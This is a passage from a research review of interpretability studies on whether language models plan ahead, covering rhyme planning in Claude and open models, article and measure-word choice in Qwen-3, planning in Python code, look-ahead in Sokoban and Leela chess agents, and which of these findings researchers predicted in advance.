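The regeneration test has a weakness, because a line's subject can make a rhyming word likely even if the model ignores rhyme. If the first line ends in "night", the second may describe the moon or the stars, and "light" is a natural ending. The chance estimate does not correct for this. A stricter control would be to have the model continue the same first lines as prose and measure how often those continuations lead to the rhyme.

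Jacopin repeated the steering on Llama 3.2 3B and found that the share of correct rhymes fell from 60% to 30%. But Jacopin steered only at the layer 80% of the way through the model, whereas Maar and colleagues chose the best layer for each case and found that steering at the cue word usually worked in lower layers. The rerun is therefore a weak test of their main result. It does raise a fair concern about comparing models, because the steering vectors differed about tenfold in length between models. Multiplying them all by 1.5 may disturb some models much more than others.

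Maar and colleagues found similar effects in question answering. For example, when the answer to a question was "an elephant", they steered the model towards "whale" at the end of the question. Such steering made the new noun more frequent, and all 23 models also shifted from "an" to "a" before it.

They also tried subtraction questions on Gemma3 27B, such as how many keys are left if 4 of 7 are lost. For this question, steering made the model continue "Now there" with "is" in 93% of samples and answer "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" themselves without steering, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have affected the number directly, not only through the verb. This case was unusually successful. Across the test questions, the number changed at most 9% of the time.

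From these results, Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

### The cue word or the line break

Maar and colleagues found that steering at the cue word worked in every model they tested. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, where it was slightly less effective than steering at the cue word.

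In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions with probes and activation patching. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line, which came about eight tokens after the line break on average.

In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted this word clearly better than a probe at the first token of the new line. If information about the rhyme had just built up as the model wrote, the later probe should have done at least as well. The accuracy gap grew with model size, rising in Gemma-3 from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. On ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

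To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui patched activations between prompts whose cue words had similar meanings but different sounds. In one pair, the first line ended in "doom" in one prompt and "dread" in the other, and both prompts included the start of the second line, "when suddenly they". In one successful case, the researchers copied activations from the "dread" prompt into a run on the "doom" prompt, and the model continued with "heard a creaking bed".

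The table shows how often the continuation rhymed with the other prompt's cue word when the researchers patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Patched at the cue word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the other ten models, patching the line break changed the rhyme at most 7% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, but changing those activations had almost no effect on what the models wrote.

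Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed that the information that determines the rhyme moves from the cue word to the line break, which Ma and Rui call a handoff. Patching the cue word was highly effective in early layers. Its effect dropped sharply around layer 30, while the effect of patching the line break rose and reached 63% at layer 33.

The 63% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. It comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and the success rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. But Ma and Rui found the same contrast between the models when they steered between ten rhyme families, using 20 test prompts for each pair of families. Steering at the line break succeeded in 85% to 95% of cases in Gemma-3-27B between layers 30 and 40, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

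Size alone can't explain this pattern, since the Qwen and Llama models are larger than Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues also found the effect in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, while the larger Gemma-3-12B did not show it. Tokenization doesn't explain the pattern either. Gemma treats a comma and the line break after it as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them into one. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also use two tokens and show no effect at the line break. Ma and Rui leave open what in the design or training of Gemma-3-27B is responsible.

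### How attention carries the rhyme

If the line break contains information about the rhyme, attention must have brought it there from the cue word. To find the attention heads responsible in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui ranked heads by how strongly the line break attended to the cue word. The top three had at least 95% of their attention on that word. Patching any single head at the line break, or the top three together, had no measurable effect, but patching the top five made 46% of the lines rhyme with the other prompt's cue word.

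A second experiment isolated the route through these heads. The researchers changed only the cue word's activations, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The rhyme changed in 57% of samples. Replacing all the activations at the line break in the best layer had changed it in 63%, so the five heads reproduced 90% of that effect. Randomly chosen heads and the MLPs at the line break had no effect.

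All five heads are in layers 28 and 30, which fits the timing of the handoff. The exact number of heads is less certain, because sets of five to nine heads gave success rates between 44% and 57%, and with only five prompt pairs these differences could be due to chance.

Maar and colleagues studied how later tokens retrieve the rhyme in Gemma2 9B. They steered the model at the line break in layer 27 and examined points in the second line where the steered and unsteered versions diverged. After "And stood for years, enduring", for example, the unsteered model preferred "every trick", while the model steered towards rhymes with "pain" preferred "sun and rain".

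Two heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, carried most of this effect. The researchers ran the model without steering but gave these two heads the outputs they had produced under steering. They then compared the scores of the first tokens of the two continuations. If *d* is the score of the steered continuation minus that of the normal one, the share of the steering effect recovered is

(*d*<sub>patched</sub> − *d*<sub>normal</sub>) / (*d*<sub>steered</sub> − *d*<sub>normal</sub>).

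In the "brick" couplet, *d* was −2.60 normally, 5.48 under steering and 4.61 with the two heads patched, so patching the heads recovered 89% of the increase from steering (7.21 / 8.08). In the other three couplets, it recovered 59%, 66% and 93%. The heads can therefore matter a great deal, but the couplets were chosen for analysis, so these percentages don't measure the average effect.

The two heads attended to both the cue word and the line break throughout the second line, but they contributed much to the model's choice of token only at certain points, usually towards the end.

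These findings come from different models, so they do not establish a complete circuit in either one. Another experiment by Maar and colleagues, which helps connect them, prevented later tokens in Gemma3 27B from attending to the cue word, the line break or both. The model rhymed poorly when both were blocked, but when only one was blocked it still rhymed well and wrote lines that led up to the rhyme. The best regeneration scores, however, required access to both.

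This result also answers Ma and Rui's concern that patching in their experiment might have forced the model to use information at the line break that it would not normally use. When the cue word was blocked, Gemma3 27B could still rhyme, so it can use what it has stored at the line break without patching. It could also rhyme when the line break was blocked, so it does not depend on that position alone. The line break seems to hold a second copy of the information, and the model can use either copy.

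### Small models seem to choose late

Several experiments suggest that the smallest models do not select a rhyme until they reach it. After the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B failed their planning test on Claude's couplet, Nainani and colleagues inspected the features that led to the last word of its line, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Some represented sounds such as "et", and others represented compulsion, which the first line expresses in "had to grab it". Features that promoted "habit" itself mattered only just before the model wrote the word, so the model seems to have combined a sound and a theme at that point.

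Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, at first reported a closer match with Claude. "Prolepsis" here means that a network commits to a choice early and no later layer corrects it. Jacopin gave Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B four-line poems with only the last word missing, suppressed features for the natural rhyme, and injected a feature for another word at each position in turn. In one poem for Gemma, injecting at one position raised the probability of "around" to 0.457, while injecting at any other position left it near 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup>.

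The intervention worked only at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the missing word, so the model had no intermediate words left to plan. At the line break, the same intervention had no effect on the rhyme. The result looks like the sharp peak that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, but Jacopin states in a revised version from July 2026 that the study replicated the existence of a single effective position, not its location.

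Jacopin also measured which heads changed their attention during the intervention. In Gemma, a head in layer 21 changed most, with its attention to the edited position falling from 31.6% to 27.0%. In Llama, the head that changed most differed from poem to poem. The Gemma result comes from a single prompt for each of two transcoders. Jacopin did not test whether changing the heads would alter the rhyme, so this evidence is weaker than the patching results for the larger Gemma models.

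In a follow-up, Jacopin had the models write a whole line and injected the new word's feature at the preceding line break. With one of the Gemma transcoders, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the end of the line did not change to rhyme with it. For example, one line began with "Around" but still ended in "out", as the original rhyme required.

The features used in this experiment might not have captured the plan, so Jacopin also patched Gemma 2 2B's full activations at the line break, using activations from a poem that was identical up to that point except for its cue word. The line ended in the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. The test could detect a success rate of about 1.4%. The two sets of activations differed, so the line break contained some information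 about the cue word, but the model did not use it for the rhyme.

Together with Ma and Rui's results, this is strong evidence that small Gemma models do not store a usable rhyme at the line break. It does not rule out a plan at the cue word, where Maar and colleagues found an effect in models of every size.

### Planning or looking back?

The main rival explanation is that most models look back at the cue word when they reach the rhyme, instead of planning the rhyme in advance. Every token in the second line can attend to the cue word, so a model could write "And stood for years, enduring every" mainly for its meaning, then look up the sound of "brick" and only then choose "trick".

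Steering at the cue word can't distinguish planning from looking back at the cue word when the rhyme is due. If researchers shift the activations at "brick" towards words that rhyme with "pain", a model that looks back will pick up the new sound there and end its line with "rain", as would a model that had planned its rhyme from the cue word. Patching the cue word in an early layer is even less informative, because it is almost the same as replacing the word in the prompt, and any model that can rhyme should then rhyme with the replacement.

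A model that plans a rhyme must also look back, because later tokens have to retrieve the plan through attention. The explanations differ in what is retrieved. A model that has planned retrieves the word or a set of candidates, while one that has not retrieves only the sound of the first line's ending and still has to choose a word that matches.

Changes in the middle of the line are more informative than the last word. If a model used the cue word only when it reached the rhyme, the cue would not lead it to write "sun and" before "rain". The results from Gemma2 9B therefore count against this simplest form of looking back. But the model could use the sound a few words earlier to favour phrases that often end in a matching word, which would fit the observation that the two heads contribute mainly towards the end of the line.

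Whether that counts as planning depends on the definition. Maar and colleagues require only that an earlier representation encode some property of the later word. A representation of the sound of "brick" meets this requirement because the later word has to rhyme with it. The paper's claim that planning is universal is plausible in this broad sense, but much less convincing if planning means choosing a particular word in advance, because "brick" has the same sound whether or not the model has chosen a later word.

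The activations at the line break in Gemma2 9B seem to include the rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues found a feature that is active on words that rhyme with "night". It is also active at the line break after a first line with that ending, when the model will soon need the rhyme, but not at the line break after the second line. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B did not respond to the line break this way. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B could likewise be copying the sound of the cue word without selecting a word that rhymes with it.

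A better test is to steer between two words that rhyme, since the sound then stays the same. Maar and colleagues tried this with "light" and "night" after a first line ending in "tight". Steering at the line break changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. They report that steering towards a single word worked much less well than steering towards a rhyme family, and suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. But they computed the steering vectors from first lines written to suggest one of the two words, so the vectors may have shifted the subject of the line instead of a choice of word.

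The evidence from Claude is stronger on this point. Claude ended its line with the injected "green" even though it did not rhyme, which a model that only looked up the sound of the cue word would not have done. However, Lindsey and colleagues tested each position with a feature for a word, so their test would not have shown whether Claude also consults the sound of the cue word. Claude could store a planned word at the line break and still look back at the first line to check the rhyme.

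## Do open models shape a line to fit the word they plan?

Open models can prepare for a coming word when the preparation is short, such as writing "an" because the next word will be "accountant". There is much less evidence that they build a whole line of verse towards a chosen rhyme, as Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes does. The most detailed study is by Hanna and Ameisen, who examined five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used one model family to see how planning changes with size.

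### Writing "an" before "accountant"

The simplest task used descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". Of the 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an".

The researchers measured recall for "an", the share of those 105 descriptions that the model continued with "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", so their recall for "an" was zero. It rose through the 4B and 8B models and exceeded 0.8 at 14B. Every model's recall for the more common "a" was above 0.8.

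A second task required subtraction. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is", because one dog remains. The 0.6B and 1.7B models failed, the 4B model did slightly worse than chance, and the 8B and 14B models were always right. The small models could do the subtraction but did not use the answer to choose the verb before it. When the researchers supplied the verb, these models gave the right number even if the verb was wrong, as in "there are 1 dog".

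To find out how the larger models did this, Hanna and Ameisen computed attribution graphs. In the 14B model's graph for the financial-records prompt, features for accountants and accounting were active at "is" and activated other features that promote "an". The researchers then wrote a rule to find such planning features automatically. It selected features that were active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned noun or responded to it in at least five of the ten texts that activated them most.

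When a model had chosen the right article, they set its planning features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. When a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because the models write "a" unless something raises the probability of "an". Zeroing randomly chosen features occasionally did harm, but boosting them did not help.

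Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often got "an" wrong. When these models failed, far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. They seem to have the same mechanism as the 14B model but to activate it less reliably.

### Is there a simpler explanation?

A feature for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" directly, without an intermediate step, just because the two point in similar directions in the model's activations. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features again but froze all the others at their original values, which blocked indirect effects. Zeroing the planning features now did less harm, and boosting them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an".

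When the researchers boosted the planning features in the middle of unrelated children's stories, the models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. So the planned noun seems to affect the article mainly where the sentence already calls for one.

A more serious objection is that the model might store "an accountant" as a single phrase. It would then write "an" as the start of that phrase, without planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the model first has to calculate the number. Their reply is reasonable but not decisive, because "is" and "1" also often occur together, and planning features were more common when the answer was a small number.

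The researchers got stronger evidence by forcing the wrong article. The best models still wrote the intended noun in 30% to 40% of cases. A stored phrase that begins with "an" would not explain why a model continues "a" with "accountant", so the noun must have some representation of its own. The phrase could still contribute in other cases.

The ability also varied between languages. In Chinese, a noun often needs a particular measure word before it, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". The researchers swapped planning features between ten sentences that called for different measure words. The measure word changed as expected in 20% to 52.2% of cases, generally more often in larger models. Blocking indirect effects made the swap about half as effective. Results for Spanish articles were weaker. Recall of "la" never rose above 0.6, and the models had few planning features for the nouns. Hanna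 and Ameisen conclude that the models learn to plan for one task at a time and have no general planning mechanism.

### How Qwen-3 finds a rhyme

In all these tasks, the planned word comes almost immediately, but couplets can test planning over a longer distance. The researchers had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so that the smaller models could not succeed by recalling famous poems. They counted a rhyme as correct if a pronouncing dictionary gave the last words of the two lines the same vowel and final consonants.

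The larger models rhymed more than half the time, and the 14B model did so about 60% of the time. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", for example, the 0.6B model ended its line with "sing" and the 14B model with "fruit". The 14B model's score was about 80% when the researchers also accepted words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

For up to 100 successful couplets per model, the researchers traced the rhyming word back through an attribution graph. One first line ended in "stayed", and the 14B model ended the second with "laid". The graphs for larger models suggest that they usually work like this:

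1. The model begins the second line with little sign of planning.
2. Partway through the line, features that signal its approaching end become active.
3. These features make the model attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark a line ending.
4. Attention brings features for the sound "-ayed" into the second line, and they promote "laid".

The researchers tested these steps on couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly. The results below are for models larger than 0.6B.

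| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Boost the "near end of line" features early in the second line | the rhyme came more than two tokens early |
| Suppress these features throughout the second line | fewer than 20% of lines rhymed |
| Suppress the "end of line" features in the first line | fewer than 20% of lines rhymed |
| Stop five attention heads from attending to the end of the first line | more lines rhymed than after either suppression, but far fewer than normal |

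This is good evidence that Qwen-3 uses earlier text to find the rhyme when it nears the end of the line. It also fits Ma and Rui's patching results, in which Qwen-3 models relied on the first line's last word.

### Does the new line suit the new rhyme?

A model that retrieves the rhyme sound late could still have used it earlier to choose its words. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a rhyme from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This effect is fairly strong, since the 14B model normally rhymed only 60% of the time and the method for finding rhyme features missed many.

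Steering also changed the middle of the line. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line departed from the original sooner than a second version sampled at random did. However, backward planning requires the middle words to make the planned ending fit, and they could change without leading towards the new rhyme.

The researchers therefore took the original second line and the steered one and removed the last word from each. They kept the first line, continued to steer the model towards the new rhyme, and had it complete both versions. If we write *L*<sub>old</sub> and *L*<sub>new</sub> for the two shortened lines, the test measures

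*P*(new rhyme | *L*<sub>new</sub>, steering) − *P*(new rhyme | *L*<sub>old</sub>, steering).

A clearly positive difference would mean that the model had shaped the steered line to fit the new rhyme. But the model reached the new rhyme about as often from either line, so the difference was close to zero.

When the researchers turned the steering off, the model completed the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so a line written toward one rhyme could often end with another. The model completed its original line with the original rhyme almost every time, but the researchers had selected couplets where it had already found that rhyme.

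Hanna and Ameisen conclude from these results that the models plan forward, because the rhyme features affect the last word, but show no strong backward planning. The 8B and 14B models did show a slight effect in the expected direction.

### Planning within a phrase

In some couplets, the models seemed to plan a few words ahead. In one that ended "in the night", the 14B model had an active feature for "night" before it wrote that word. The feature represented that particular word rather than a rhyme sound, and the words "in the" lead up to it.

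The researchers tested such features in fragments of children's stories, where the model had no rhyme to complete. Boosting a "night" feature changed a sentence about a girl who saw a cat and began to follow it to "She saw a cat in the night". Boosting a "dream" feature often led to phrases such as "recurring dream" or "American dream".

These cases were rare. The researchers checked whether each output contained the target word, whether it made sense up to that word, and whether the preceding words had changed to suit it. Even in the 14B model, only 10% of outputs met all three conditions, and the results depended on steering strength. The features also appeared in only a small minority of couplets. The stored-phrase objection is harder to dismiss here, because "in the night" and "recurring dream" are familiar phrases. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features may work by promoting short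 word sequences that end in the target.

They offer a possible reason why longer plans are rare. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token of an existing text. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant". Its mistake does not make the next prediction harder, so training puts less pressure on it to learn to plan. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might create more pressure, since the model would have to continue from its mistakes.

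### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in computer code, where an early choice can determine whether a program works. They studied Gemma-2-2B on 60 short Python exercises that its instruction-tuned version had solved. As in their couplet test, they suppressed features that promote a later token. They counted the result as planning if that token disappeared and the tokens leading up to it changed, and as improvisation if the features affected that token only immediately before the model wrote it.

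A third category, "can't say", covers cases where the later token was already in the prompt or the suppression produced nonsense. After excluding these cases, the researchers classified 13 of the 60 tasks as planned and 11 as improvised, leaving 36 with neither label. The model could also switch between planning and improvising within a task, and the researchers found no clear rule for when it did.

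In one planned task, the program had to sort pairs of values by the second value. The model wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the 1 means "second" because Python counts from zero. Features that promote "1" were active at "sorted", well before the model wrote the number. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote `sorted(marks)` instead. The program then sorted the pairs by their first value and failed its tests.

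In another task, the model normally used a formula containing *n* + 2. Suppressing features that promote "2" led it to start an incorrect recursive calculation instead.

These examples show that the features affect the structure of the program, but they are weaker evidence that the model planned a particular token. Once the model closed the bracket in the sorting task, there was no place left for "1", so the number's absence is little further evidence. A feature that represents "sort by the second value" could have the same effect without representing the later token "1". Some features were also hard to interpret because the later token was among the ten they promoted most, but the other nine had nothing to do with the task.

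Nainani and colleagues also tested the base model, before instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In the formula task, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features produced the correct formula. They infer that instruction tuning improves the choice among plans the base model can already form. This fits their examples, but the comparison is small and favours the tuned model, because it includes only tasks the tuned model had solved.

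### Why two tests of backward planning disagree

Maar and colleagues reported backward planning in every model they tested, including Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain why Hanna and Ameisen found so little. The two studies' tests measure different things. The steering may also account for part of the difference, because Maar and colleagues used whole activations at the most effective layer and position, while Hanna and Ameisen changed only the rhyme features they could identify.

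In the earlier couplet whose first line ends in "brick", steering towards rhymes with "pain" changed the preferred ending from "every trick" to "sun and rain". Neither team ran both tests on this couplet, but we can work out what each would involve.

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| Text to complete | "And stood for years, enduring sun and" | this line and, separately, "And stood for years, enduring every" |
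| First line | removed | kept |
| Steering towards "pain" | off | on |
| Sign of backward planning | more rhymes with "pain" than chance would predict | more rhymes with "pain" after "sun and" than after "every" |

The steered line would probably pass the first test, because "sun and" leads naturally to "rain". It might still fail the second, because with steering on, the model could complete the old line as "enduring every strain", which also rhymes with "pain". If it did this often enough, the two lines would score equally, even though "sun and" does make "rain" more likely. Unlike the first test, which detects any lean towards the rhyme, the second detects one only if the new words make a rhyme more likely than the old words do.

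Both tests would correctly show no backward planning in a model that looks back at "brick" only when it needs the last word. Steering that changed only the rhyme sound would leave "enduring every" unchanged. In the first test, the model would then produce rhymes with "pain" no more often than chance. In the second, the old and new lines would be identical, so they would score equally.

The first test can still give a false positive when a line's subject happens to favour the rhyme. This is mainly a problem for unsteered lines, because steering introduces a new rhyme that has no special connection to the first line's subject. However, the steering itself may bring in a new subject.

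A model that looks back when it is a few words from the end of a line, and chooses "sun and" because it leads to "rain", would pass the first test. But it could easily fail the second if the old line also had room for the new rhyme. The Qwen-3 circuit could work this way, since the features that trigger the look back typically respond two to four tokens before the end of a line. This would explain most of the disagreement, because the models would shape only the last few words to suit the rhyme.

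To check this, researchers could remove more than the last word. If "And stood for years" already made rhymes with "pain" more likely than the opening of an unsteered line did, the model would have started preparing for the rhyme early. An effect that appeared only after "sun and" would mean the model prepared only at the end.

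## Which findings were predicted in advance, and which came as a surprise?

Researchers expected to find planning in the Sokoban agent and something like search in Leela. Anthropic's team expected Claude to improvise its rhymes and was surprised to find that it planned some of them. Nearly all of these expectations were published only alongside the results, so readers mostly have to trust the researchers' memory of what they expected. The researchers mention no preregistration (a plan, filed before an experiment, that fixes what would count as success) and no dated forecast of a main result, though such a forecast may exist.

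### Sokoban: explaining behaviour that already looked like planning

Bush and colleagues looked for plans because earlier agents of the same design had behaved as if they planned. According to the project summary, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, the researchers expected a planning agent to represent where it and the boxes would each go next, because nothing else moves in Sokoban. They probed for these two concepts and found both.

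The summary also says what the rival explanations implied for later experiments. Extra thinking time should make the decoded plan more accurate if the agent built it step by step, but need not if the agent only looked up stored responses. A search procedure should also still produce coherent routes on unfamiliar kinds of level, where memorised heuristics might fail. Both results matched planning, but the first test separates the explanations better, because simple rules for each box could also handle extra boxes.

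Either experiment could have contradicted the researchers' expectations. But the summary presents those expectations next to the results, so readers can't tell which expectations the researchers held before they saw the data.

The researchers give no sign of having expected routes to grow from boxes and targets at the same time. The summary describes this as notably different from the forward planning common in agents with an explicit model of their world. An expectation carried over from Sokoban also proved wrong in Mini PacMan, so the researchers had to try other concepts. The Mini PacMan probes are therefore weaker evidence than the Sokoban probes, which tested a specific guess.

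The agent's pacing was unexpected, because walking in circles loses it points. The researchers then suspected that the agent was gaining computing time by pacing. If so, giving it that time in advance should reduce the pacing. *Pacing Outside the Box* reports that 82.39% of the loops disappeared when the network had to think for *N* steps before starting a loop of *N* steps.

### Chess: a strong belief and an unexpected square

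Jenner's main reason for starting the Leela project was to practise describing complex algorithms in a network without working out every detail. In his post on the work, he attributes about 35% of his motivation to this, and about 10% each to obtaining a real example of learned search and to finding out whether such search arises naturally. Much of the rest was that the project seemed fun and interesting. He warns readers not to take the percentages too seriously.

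He already believed that Leela did something like search. He had heard that OpenAI's language model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess well enough that it might need to search internally, and later learned that Leela's network was much stronger. He writes that he "felt pretty convinced" that any network this strong had to do something "search-like". He told Filan that Leela's strength was the main reason he was optimistic at the start.

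Jenner was much less sure that his team would find clear signs of search. He had assumed that finding evidence would require understanding the network. He later called this a bad assumption, because good evidence was easy to find while most of the algorithm remained unknown. He had also expected to need new techniques, but patching and probing were enough.

The team's first idea was to probe for future board positions. This was difficult because researchers must choose how to encode a future board, and two encodings that seem equivalent to a person may not be equally easy for a linear probe to read. They must also choose which future to look for when several are plausible.

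The team's main clue came from an early patching experiment, in which the researchers were surprised by how much the third move's landing square mattered. Jenner's account suggests that this result was at least partly a discovery, although it looks like a successful prediction in the paper, which introduces the experiment with a guess that Leela stores information about moves on the squares involved. The later experiments can more fairly be called predictions, since the team designed its probe around what patching had already shown.

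The team also chose its central claim after seeing what it could support. Jenner told Filan that they would ideally have found a clear search tree but had to settle for something broader. They chose their definition of look-ahead mainly because it described "what we can show the model is actually doing". The result therefore agrees with Jenner's original belief only in part, because it shows that Leela uses future moves but not that it searches.

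Jenner also describes many observations that the team never followed up. For example, one attention head seemed to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but it did not make it into the paper. The experiments he chose produced interesting results significantly more often towards the end of the project than at the beginning. He thinks this was largely because he knew the model and the data better. This suggests that he had become better at predicting Leela's behaviour, but the improvement can't be measured without a record of his guesses.

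The commenter who argued for pattern recognition, by contrast, had thought that transformers do not learn search in chess, and had already started building a benchmark of surprising moves to test this. For the proposed experiment with a missing checkmate pattern, the commenter expected the network to recognise few or none of these checkmates, while Jenner expected it to succeed if the pattern was narrow.

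Another commenter argued that a network that can follow one line of play should be able to follow several in parallel, and suggested looking for this in Leela. In 2025, Cruz reported that Leela's choice can depend on later moves in two different lines. The comment is the closest the chess work comes to a public prediction, though the commenter offered it only as a suggestion and did not say what would count against it.

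### Rhyme: how surprised was Anthropic?

Anthropic writes that in the poetry study it "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". In the TIME article *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, Perrigo (2025) similarly reports that the researchers expected Claude to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. He adds that Claude's planning contradicted a view of language models common "in at least some quarters".

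Joshua Batson, a co-author of the paper, described a weaker expectation, telling VentureBeat that before the research "I would have guessed the model is thinking ahead in various contexts". He considered the poem the most compelling evidence so far of that ability.

A reader of Anthropic's announcement on the forum LessWrong found it "shocking" that the team had not expected planning. The reader argued that language models since at least GPT-2 had written poetry too well to be improvising every rhyme. A reply on the team's behalf said the researchers had not ruled out planning in general. It said they had several hypotheses, including something they had not thought of, and that planning in poetry was not obviously the best one until they saw the evidence.

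These statements are compatible if the team expected Claude to plan in some situations but not when writing a rhyming line. The surprise would then be narrower than the announcement suggests, because the team would already have expected that a language model can plan. All of the statements date from the day of publication or later, so they can't show how confident the team was beforehand.

Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, also thought planning made sense. In a comment reposted in the same discussion, he writes that many researchers, including himself, had believed that predicting the next word very well requires doing much more. His example, which the team left out of its paper, resembles the one about the accountant. Claude anticipates "astronomer" when it begins an answer with "An".

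Earlier research gave some support to this view. Pal and colleagues decoded tokens a few steps ahead in 2023, and Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in a chess-playing network in 2024. Lindsey and colleagues say the poem adds to earlier evidence of planning in language models and game-playing networks. Ma and Rui also cite research showing that AlphaZero represents chess concepts, and that transformers trained on the board game Othello represent the board in a form that researchers can edit. Those findings made hidden planning more plausible, but a network can represent the current board without planning ahead.

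Other evidence gave less reason to expect that researchers would find planning in language models. In 2024, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 gained little from preparing information for later tokens, though their test could miss some kinds of planning. Jenner told Filan that year that planning in a language model might look quite different from what he had found in Leela and would be much harder to study.

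Improvisation was a reasonable guess, since later results show that some open models can rhyme with little sign of planning whole lines. Anyone who thought good rhymes required planning was right about Claude in some poems but would have been wrong about some other models.

Hindsight can also make a result seem more obvious than it was. The reply to the reader describes an earlier Anthropic project that found features for the word "the" in particular contexts. The researchers first suspected a bug and investigated for some time before they understood why the model would need such features. Afterwards, the reason seemed obvious to them.

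### Testing Claude's result on other models

Once Anthropic had published its finding, other researchers could test it. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that they suspected similar mechanisms were at work beyond their examples but could not guarantee it. Failure to find the mechanism in another model would therefore count against treating it as typical, but would not refute what they found in Claude.

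Maar and colleagues started from the Claude result and found that steering at a single token changed the rhyme in most of the models they tested. The more specific claim about the line break mostly failed. Ma and Rui reported results for every model, so readers can see how often it failed and where it succeeded.

Hanna and Ameisen cite the Claude result as their reason to look for long-range planning in Qwen-3, but they seldom found it. Ameisen had also worked on the Claude study, so a desire to confirm the earlier result is unlikely to explain their negative finding. They were surprised to find signs of planning on a simpler task, where even models that usually chose the wrong article had features for the planned noun. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, a 2025 abstract with much the same findings, presents the strict definition of planning together with the results, so it doesn't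 show that the researchers had fixed their standard before the experiments.

A few people made informal forecasts between the Claude result and these studies. Batson told VentureBeat that such planning was "probably happening all over the place". A commenter on Anthropic's post made a similar guess, citing choosing articles and writing Python code, where a model may have to state a function's return type before writing the function.

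The forecast about articles held for the largest Qwen-3 model. The evidence from code is mixed, and Nainani and colleagues did not specifically test return types. Both forecasts left open how often planning should occur and which models should show it, so almost any mix of successes and failures would be consistent with them.

| Finding | Earlier expectation | Public before the result? | Outcome |
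|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent represents where it and the boxes will go | it would, if it planned | no | as expected |
| Sokoban routes grow from both ends | none stated | no | not predicted |
| Leela uses future moves | something like search | no | partly as expected |
| Third move's landing square matters in Leela | no reason in the network's design | no | surprise |
| Claude plans some of its rhymes | improvisation | no | surprise |
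| Weaker Qwen-3 models have features for planned nouns | none stated | no | surprise |
| Steering at one token changes rhymes in open models | similar to Claude | yes, as a claim about Claude | held in most models |
| Open models use the line break as a planning site | same as Claude | yes, as a claim about Claude | failed in most models |

### Choosing a case, fixing a label and predicting a result

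People sometimes describe the Claude study as if its interventions had confirmed a prediction. This runs together three steps that protect against different mistakes.

Lindsey and colleagues say they chose cases that looked interesting, but tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing them. They therefore selected a poem for its attribution graph, not because an intervention had already worked on it. This safeguard is useful, but it works fully only if researchers also publish the chosen cases in which the interventions failed.

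The second is fixing feature labels before an intervention, which Lindsey and colleagues also report doing. When they injected the "rabbit" feature into one poem, Claude ended the line with "hare". If they could have renamed the feature afterwards, they could have called it "small furry animals" and counted the result as a perfect match. Because the label was already fixed, readers can see that the match was only approximate.

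Perrigo instead writes that the researchers identified the purpose of a rhyme feature by suppressing it, after which Claude ended the line with "jaguar". If they had labelled the feature that way, the same result could not also have confirmed the label. The paper's account of the order is more likely to be right, since it comes from the people who ran the experiment.

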